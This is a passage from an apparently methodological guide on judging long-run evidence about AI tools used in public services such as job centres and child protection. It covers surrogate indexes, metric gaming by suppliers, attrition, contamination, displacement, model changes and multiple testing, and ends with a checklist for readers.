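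They suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That would be risky for an AI tool, because the early outcomes could miss a harm. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes how the index can also overstate benefits if early success in the older data led to further investment. Suppose that people in the older cohort who found a job within a year then got free training from their employers, and that employers have since stopped offering it. The index will count the benefits of the training as benefits of finding a job early, and so predict too large an effect for the new tool.

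### Effects that the early outcomes miss

Suppose the score leads caseworkers to steer clients towards permanent jobs in a shrinking trade. After one year, these jobs look the same in the register as other permanent jobs. But after three years, only 60 per cent of the 350 people with permanent jobs in the score group are in work, instead of the expected 80 per cent. That is 210 people instead of 280, which reduces the group's total from 550 to 480.

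The comparison group still has 510 people in work, so the true effect is a loss of 3 points. The index predicts a gain of 4 points, with an interval that seems to rule out harm. A larger trial would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate. Effects that bypass the surrogate are common in practice, according to *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026).

Researchers can at least report how large an unseen effect would have to be to change the conclusion. If they think unseen effects could raise or lower the score group's employment by up to 5 points, they would put the true effect between −1 and 9 points, before allowing for chance. Even that range is too narrow in this example, because the unseen effect is −7 points. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal method for calculating the range of possible long-run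 effects when surrogacy may fail.

A small early effect may be misleading. In the Swiss refugee trial, GeoMatch's effect on employment appeared only after the first year. Because the first-year effect was close to zero, an index based only on first-year employment would have predicted almost no lasting gain. The trial did not test a fuller index. Refugees' progress in German or French might have revealed the gain sooner if the register had recorded it.

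Online companies face the same problem on a shorter timescale. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that early benefits rarely turn into later harms, or the reverse. In 200 experiments at Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of results would have matched those based on two months 95 per cent of the time. But two months is a very short time for measuring effects on jobseekers, and there were exceptions even online. When Facebook stopped sending some people its less relevant notifications, they at first spent less time on the site than the comparison group, but after a year they spent more.

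The experts also found that using a short-run version of the outcome, such as early visits to a site to predict later ones, was often hard to improve on. But in California, that approach gave almost double the true effect. The findings may differ partly because the experts mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the right decision. An estimate twice the true size can still lead to the right decision, but it would badly mislead an agency deciding whether a tool is worth its cost.

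Some tools also keep affecting people after researchers have measured the early outcomes. If a pupil uses an AI tutor every day for three years, first-year marks can't reflect the tutor's effect in the third year. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) extends the index to treatments that stay in use. The original method is better suited to a single decision, such as one about a training course.

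### Models trained on the early outcome

An early outcome becomes less reliable as a surrogate when a developer trains the model to improve that outcome. Suppose the job centre's supplier optimises a new version of the tool to maximise the number of people who get any job within a year. The new version recommends temporary agency work to many more clients. In a new trial, 200 people in the score group have temporary jobs that they would not otherwise have had.

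In the older cohort, people with temporary jobs were twice as likely to be in work after three years as people without jobs, partly because healthier and more motivated people found such jobs by themselves. In this example, the jobs that the tool adds don't affect anyone's later prospects.

| Situation after one year | Number in the score group | Predicted to be in work after three years | Actually in work after three years |
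|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Temporary job they would have had anyway | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Temporary job because of the tool | 200 | 120 | 60 |
| No job | 300 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 570 | 510 |

The comparison group has 510 people in work, as before. The index predicts a gain of 6 points, but the true effect is zero. If the tool moved 400 people into such jobs instead of 200, the predicted gain would double to 12 points, but the true effect would still be zero. A supplier who tested ten versions and kept the one with the highest index could easily choose the version whose benefits the index overstates most.

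Sigerson and colleagues use the term "metric gaming" for raising a short-term measure without improving the long-run outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a platform might find from past experiments that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If a team then sends notifications every seven days, it can raise the early figure without keeping anyone for longer. Athey and colleagues give as examples clickbait, which gets clicks but no sales, and teaching to the test.

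They recommend using several early outcomes, because a treatment is less likely to distort all of them. The job centre could add wages, hours and whether people had stayed with the same employer. It should also ask the supplier what outcome the model was trained to improve, and be especially wary of an index that gives that outcome a large weight.

### Newer methods

In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) address hidden characteristics that affect both early and late outcomes. They tested their method on Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. Trainees earn little at first because they are in class instead of at work. But in the older data, low early earnings often reflect low ability, so an ordinary index predicts poor long-run outcomes for the trainees.

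Their method uses two imperfect indicators of the hidden characteristic, here called V and Z. Both datasets must contain V, but only the older one needs Z. Among people with the same ability, background and early outcomes, Z must be unrelated to the late outcome. Among people with the same ability and background, V must be unrelated to the treatment, the early outcomes and Z. Researchers then look for a function h that satisfies

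E[Y | Z, S, X] = E[h(V, S, X) | Z, S, X]

in the older data, and use h in place of μ in the new study. In the simplest version, they predict V from Z, the early outcomes and the background facts, and then predict the late outcome using this prediction instead of V itself. This removes much of the noise in V as a measure of ability.

For the test, Hung and Chen randomly split the trial's participants into two groups, then hid the late outcome in one and the treatment in the other. The true effect on fourth-year earnings was 15.30 dollars a week. The ordinary index, based on earnings and employment in the second and third years, gave an estimate of 7.05 dollars, and the new method gave 16.43.

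That is impressive, but the new estimate has a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 32 dollars, which also includes the ordinary estimate. The choice of indicators is also open to doubt. V indicated whether someone had a high school equivalency certificate, and Z whether their mother tongue was English. Employers may care about both regardless of a person's ability, which would violate the assumptions.

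An early outcome can also predict a later one without carrying any of the programme's effect. In *Redesigning Policies for Lasting Impact with Causal Graphs*, Anderer, Kaynar and Mitrofanov try to identify the early outcomes that do. Their algorithm tests which variables are still related when others are held constant, and uses the results to draw a graph of likely causes. They then keep only surrogates that lie on a path from the programme to the late outcome, and adjust for other early outcomes where necessary.

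A test of the graph method used data from a Ugandan programme that gave young adults about 400 dollars each to learn and set up in a skilled trade. After four years, recipients earned 38 per cent more than the comparison group. After nine years that gain had largely disappeared, but recipients still owned more durable goods and were more likely to work in a skilled trade. Using only surrogates from the first two years, the graph method identified the three outcomes with clear nine-year effects and estimated no effect on the other six. An index using every early outcome also predicted a lasting move out of farming, which was not statistically clear in the nine-year results.

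The graph method predicted the pattern of effects correctly but not their sizes. It predicted that the grants would raise the share in skilled trades by 9.5 percentage points, less than half of the 19.7 points in the trial. When it finds no path, it reports an effect of exactly zero, so it can miss a weak but real effect in a small sample. It also assumes there are no hidden common causes, the problem Hung and Chen set out to solve. Neither method can detect an effect that bypasses all the early outcomes.

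*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) uses the average results of many past experiments to learn how early outcomes relate to late ones. This relaxes both the surrogacy and comparability assumptions, but it requires at least as many experiments as early measurements, and usually far more. Large online platforms run over 10,000 experiments a year, yet Sigerson and colleagues report that few platforms have enough long experiments. A single job centre could not run that many, but employment services in several countries could pool their trials.

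Athey and colleagues propose a public library of surrogate indexes that have matched long-run results, which would help agencies choose early outcomes. But *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out that an index that performs well in one trial may not do so in another.

### Reporting in two stages

An agency can use an index without relying on it completely if it publishes the early estimate as provisional and commits to checking it against the registers. The pre-analysis plan should also name the early outcomes, the older cohort, the method for building the index and the month of the check. Researchers should get permission for both rounds of register data at the start, so they don't have to apply again after the agency has lost interest.

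The table shows how the two reports might look if the tool steered people into a shrinking trade, as in the earlier example.

| | Provisional report, April 2029 | Register check, April 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers measure | Employment after one year, used to predict employment after three | Actual employment after three years |
| Estimated effect | +4 points | −3 points |
| 95 per cent interval | 2.1 to 5.9 points, if the assumptions hold | −7.4 to 1.4 points |
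| Range if unseen effects are up to 5 points either way | −1 to 9 points, before allowing for chance | Not needed |

The provisional report should call its main figure a prediction and also give the effect on each early outcome. Its findings can justify decisions that are easy to reverse, such as continuing the trial or extending the tool to another office. They are a poor reason to give the tool to the comparison group, because that would spoil the 2031 check.

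The second report should put both estimates side by side, whatever the result. Here the check rules out the predicted gain of 4 points, but its interval is too wide to prove that the tool did harm. Readers would go on believing in the gain if the agency published only the first report, and they wouldn't learn that the index had failed if it published only the second.

The check is worth doing even if the agency has replaced the model by 2031. The result then applies to the old version, but the gap between the two estimates helps researchers judge the provisional estimate for the new one. The gap is a better guide if both versions work in similar ways. If the old version recommended training courses and the new one recommends temporary jobs, the agency will need to check the new one separately.

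## Testing whether a long-run estimate can be trusted

Even a well-designed study can give the wrong answer if it is too small, loses track of people or lasts so long that the tool changes. Readers can often spot most of these faults in the published figures without seeing the underlying data.

### Whether the study is large enough

Suppose that a share p of people have the outcome without the tool, and that researchers want to detect a difference of d with n people in each group. Chance makes the measured difference vary around the true one, with a standard error of about √(2p(1 − p)/n). An estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80 per cent of estimates to clear that bar, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in total. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for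 n gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d² ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

| Rate without the tool | Difference sought | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 48% in work | 5.2 points | about 1,500 |
| 48% in work | 2 points | about 10,000 |
| 1% have a rare event | 0.2 points (a fall of a fifth) | about 40,000 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. The top row uses the month 36 result of the Swiss refugee trial, which had about 1,000 families in each group. Bansak and colleagues set that number by agreement with the migration agency instead of calculating it. The width of their interval for the main outcome, the share of months in work, implies that they needed about 2,000 families in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 2.2 percentage points.

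When a small study finds a significant effect, the estimate is often too large. In the Swiss trial, an estimate for month 36 had to reach about 4.1 points to be significant. If the true effect was 3 points, the trial would either have found no significant effect or overstated it by more than a third.

The rule also assumes that people's outcomes are independent. If researchers randomise caseworkers, each with m clients, they must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how similar outcomes are among one caseworker's clients. With 100 clients each and a ρ of 0.02, the multiplier is almost 3. In the Colorado child protection trial, Grimon and Mills assumed two children per household and a ρ of 0.4, which adds 40 per cent to n before allowing for uneven family sizes.

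They also report the trial's power, its chance of detecting an effect, as 73 per cent for injuries and 30 per cent for diagnosed maltreatment, at a looser 10 per cent significance level. But they calculated these figures from the observed differences, and an estimate that is too large by chance will make the power look too high. It is better to calculate power from the smallest effect that would matter to the agency.

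A report of "no effect" is doubtful if its confidence interval includes worthwhile effects. Researchers can address this by adding later year groups, pooling several trials or choosing a more common outcome. Adding people from registers costs much less than adding them to a survey.

### People who leave the records

Attrition, the loss of people from follow-up, biases a comparison when the tool affects who leaves. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 jobseekers in each group, some emigrate before the third year.

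| | Tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the register | 950 | 900 |
| In work | 570 (60%) | 504 (56%) |

The apparent gain is 4 percentage points, but the tool group includes 50 more people, who may differ from the rest. Researchers can calculate how much this could matter with a method that the economist David Lee published in 2009. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) explains the method, which assumes that the tool affects departures in only one direction, here by keeping some people in the country and causing nobody to leave. Under that assumption, the 950 people in the tool group include 900 who would have stayed anyway and 50 who stayed because of the tool.

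If all 50 have jobs, removing them leaves 520 of 900 in work, or 57.8 per cent. If none do, it leaves 570 of 900, or 63.3 per cent. The effect on people who would have stayed either way is therefore between 1.8 and 7.3 points, before allowing for chance. Without the assumption, researchers must consider every possible outcome for all 150 missing people, and the range for the whole group runs from −3.4 to 11.6 points. The assumption can fail, for example if the tool helps some people find work at home and others find it abroad.

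Bounds are of little use when many people are missing from the data. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on working with AI, estimated an effect of +0.77 on one task. Calculating the bounds required trimming 29 per cent of the control group's results, and they ran from −1.58 to +1.90, so the effect could be positive or negative.

Very few people went missing from the Swiss trial's data, and the shares were almost equal in the two groups. Even if everyone missing from the GeoMatch group was out of work and everyone missing from the comparison group had a job, the gain in individual employment in month 36 would fall from 4.6 to about 2.1 points. In the opposite case, it would rise to about 6.9. The migration register doesn't record departures directly, so Bansak and colleagues inferred them from inactive records. Some of these people may have stayed in Switzerland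 without renewing their permits.

Death needs different treatment, because someone who has died has no later health or earnings to estimate. If a hospital tool saves very sick patients, the survivors in its group will be sicker on average, and the tool will seem to have made people less healthy. Researchers can avoid this by measuring an outcome that is defined for everyone, including those who die, such as whether a person is alive and in work after five years, or the number of days they spend alive and out of hospital.

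### When the comparison group gets the tool

In a long study, people in the comparison group have time to come across the tool themselves, a problem called contamination. Suppose a tool raises employment by 4 percentage points, but 40 per cent of the comparison group return to the job centre a year later, use the tool and get the same benefit. The difference between the groups shrinks to 2.4 points, and the study needs almost three times as many people to detect it.

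Removing those people from the analysis would make the estimate worse. They came back because they hadn't found work, so dropping them leaves a comparison group with unusually good prospects, and the tool could appear harmful. Researchers should keep everyone in their original group and use the exposure records to report how many people in each group had been exposed to the tool by the end of each year. If getting the tool late helps as much as getting it early, they can then divide 2.4 by 0.6, the difference in exposure, to recover the 4 points.

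Officials can also apply what they learn from the tool to cases where they don't have it. To test for this in Colorado, Grimon and Mills divided the children into four equal groups by when they entered the trial. If workers had been learning from the scores, the difference between families assessed with and without the tool should have narrowed over time. The difference was similar in the first three groups and disappeared in the last. But the last group had the shortest hospital records, and the estimates for all four groups were imprecise, so the test can't rule out learning.

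### When one person's gain is another's loss

If a tool helps one jobseeker get a vacancy that someone in the control group would have filled, a trial will overstate the tool's overall benefit, because the second person's loss widens the gap between the groups. Researchers can measure this displacement by randomising twice, first the share of people in each area who get the tool and then which people get it.

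For *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crepon, Duflo and colleagues offered intensive job counselling to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of eligible young graduates in each of 235 French labour markets. These graduates had typically gone at least six months without stable work. According to a summary by the research network J-PAL, after eight months graduates with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have found long-term work than graduates in the same areas without one. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have found it than graduates in areas with no programme. In very competitive job markets, they were 7.7 points less likely.

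The offer therefore left graduates only about 0.4 points better off than if the programme had not existed in their area. If the same figures held in an area that made offers to half its graduates, the 0.4-point gain for those with an offer and the 2.1-point loss for those without one would average to a loss of about 0.9 points. The estimates are too uncertain to show that the programme did harm, but they provide no evidence of an overall benefit. After twelve months, graduates who had received the offer were no longer doing better even than others in the same areas.

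Algorithmic advice can cause crowding, as the human counselling in France did. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with about 92,000 people on unemployment benefits in Denmark. Some of them saw a dashboard that showed the number of vacancies in their chosen occupations, suggested other occupations, or did both. The suggestions came from register data on the most common job changes among unemployed people. Where fewer than half of jobseekers got advice, it raised recipients' hours and earnings over the next year by 8.5 to 9.5 per cent. Where more than three quarters got it, recipients did no better than jobseekers without it.

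In Denmark, the losses fell on other people who also received advice, because the dashboard sent similar people towards the same vacancies. A small trial would therefore have correctly measured the benefit to its participants but poorly predicted the effect of a national launch. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) cites similar evidence of crowding from recommendation tools in Chile's school choice system.

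Developers can design a tool to spread jobseekers across firms. In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues tested a model that recommended jobseekers to firms to maximise total employment. In an experiment covering about 800,000 jobseekers and 40,000 workplaces, the recommendations raised job finding by 1 per cent.

Displacement is likely wherever people compete for a fixed number of jobs, school places or appointments. A trial in one area can partly check for this. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills tested whether children fared worse without the tool on days when it was used for more of the other families, which might happen if those families took up the available investigators. They found no sign of this, but the intervals around their estimates were wide. The Swiss trial's separate quotas did not stop refugees from competing for jobs.

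### When the model or the register changes

A ten-year study may start with one model and end with another. In the Swiss trial, the developers regularly retrained GeoMatch on new data but kept its inputs, type of model and goal the same. The result therefore applies to a method with regular retraining, not to any one version of the model. Wang and Baiocchi assume a fixed algorithm when they separate the immediate effect of a tool from the effect of getting used to it. If a supplier's update makes the model worse halfway through a study, researchers could mistake the weaker effect for officials losing interest in the tool.

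Distribution shift can also be present before a tool handles its first case. GeoMatch was meant for refugees whom officers could send to any canton, but its training data only roughly identified such people. Bansak and colleagues think this mismatch probably weakened the tool, apart from any effect of the pandemic.

A change usually shows up as an effect that differs by when people entered the study. Researchers should therefore report results by entry date and model version, and compare the gain the model predicted for each period with the gain that followed. Detecting a 2-point difference in the effect between two halves of a study takes four times as many people as detecting a 2-point overall effect, so an apparent difference between periods is often due to chance.

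A change in what a register records can look like a change in people's outcomes. When Denmark's hospital register began to include outpatient visits in 1995, the number of recorded diagnoses could rise without anyone becoming sicker. Such a change appears as a sudden jump in the same month in every group. It barely affects a randomised comparison, because both groups jump together, but it can invalidate a comparison of results before and after a tool's launch. Researchers should ask the register's owner for a list of changes and measure an outcome whose definition stayed the same throughout, such as overnight hospital stays.

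### Many outcomes and several drafts

Researchers who test many outcomes can use Holm's method to correct for the number of tests. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. They stop at the first p-value above its threshold and treat that result and all later ones as not significant. The table applies the method to five of the Swiss trial's employment outcomes, excluding the main one.

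| Outcome for any adult in the family | p-value | Threshold | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held one job for six months or more | 0.007 | 0.010 | Yes |
| In work in month 36 | 0.013 | 0.0125 | No |
| Open-ended contract after three years | 0.029 | 0.017 | No |
| Months until first job | 0.100 | 0.025 | No |
| Worked at some point in three years | 0.253 | 0.050 | No |

The result for month 36 narrowly misses significance under Holm's correction, which is strict when outcomes overlap as much as these do. Without the correction, though, three of the five would count as significant.

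In Colorado, the effect on the harm index was significant (p = 0.046), but the effects on its six components were not, with p-values from 0.063 to 0.585. The trial therefore supports a claim about harm in general better than a claim about injuries. The most striking result was a 60 per cent fall in the share of children in the worst 1 per cent of the index (p = 0.004). It would remain significant after a correction for up to 12 tests, but the researchers had not planned this test, so nobody knows how many similar ones they might have run.

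Another useful check is to look for effects where there should be none. For 11 per cent of the Colorado children assigned to the tool, workers tried to see the score but couldn't because it was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about as well as the comparison group, as we would expect if the score itself was what helped. But there were only about 250 of them, so the test is weak.

Estimates also change between drafts, as the fall in injuries in Colorado did. Earlier versions of that paper also reported, with high statistical significance, that the tool had narrowed health gaps between groups of children. Grimon and Mills later found that a software command had handled their variables wrongly, and in the current version the narrowing is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The January 2023 draft of the Danish study gives the 8.5 to 9.5 per cent gain, while the same researchers'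 undated summary for IZA World of Labor gives "more than 5%".

A revision is not a bad sign in itself, and researchers who explain one in a footnote deserve more trust than those who change a number without saying so. Readers should find the latest version, note its date and compare its main outcome with the one in the registered plan.

### What an old result says about a new model

If an agency has replaced the model by the time the long-run outcomes arrive, the supplier may argue, particularly if the old result was bad, that it no longer matters. This is sometimes fair. For example, the model in the Fribourg job-centre trial predicted poorly, so the trial is weak evidence about a model trained on better data.

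However, the same argument can make it impossible for a tool to fail a trial. The plan for the Swiss trial described any gain as a "lower bound" on what less constrained versions of GeoMatch might achieve, and added that finding no gain would not mean such versions couldn't work. Both statements have some basis, because the quotas did restrict the algorithm. But together they mean a gain would count as evidence for later versions without the lack of one counting against them. A gain also isn't really a lower bound, because a later version could do worse if the job market changes, or if it sends so many similar people to one canton that they compete with each other.

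Other results depend less on the model. The Swedish trial of private job coaching found no gain in earnings for people near the tool's cutoffs, and a more accurate score would still send such people to the same coaching. Crowding in Denmark came from giving similar advice to people who wanted similar jobs, and a better model could easily do the same. Evidence that people at medium risk benefit most from a course should also hold while the course and the job market stay much the same.

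Lessons about officials may carry over to some newer tools but not others. Grimon and Mills argue that their findings could extend to other settings where workers discuss each case as a group and know things the algorithm doesn't. If a newer tool also read the new allegation, which the Colorado tool did not, workers would have less to add and might defer to it. The old trial would then be weak evidence of how they would behave.

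An agency can partly test whether a result from an old version of an AI tool applies to a new one by running both on the same past cases. If the advice differs for only a few people, overall outcomes can't differ by much, provided officials respond to both versions in the same way. If the advice differs in half of all cases, or the new version drafts the decision instead of showing a score, the agency needs a new trial.

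### A checklist for readers

| Question to ask of a published study | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| How large an effect could it have missed? | It reports "no effect", but the interval includes a worthwhile one |
| Who is missing from the records? | The groups lost different shares of people, or one was harder to link |
| Did the comparison group get the tool later? | The study doesn't say how many did |
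| Could other people have lost out? | Participants compete for the same jobs or places, and all live in areas with the tool |
| Which version of the model did officials use? | There are no version dates, or the effect depends on when people entered |
| Did the register count the same things throughout? | The outcome jumps in every group in the same month |
| Which main outcome did the researchers name in advance? | The headline is about a different one |
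| Is this the latest draft? | The sample or the estimate changed without explanation |
| Does the result apply to the tool in use today? | The new version often gives different advice, or officials use it differently |
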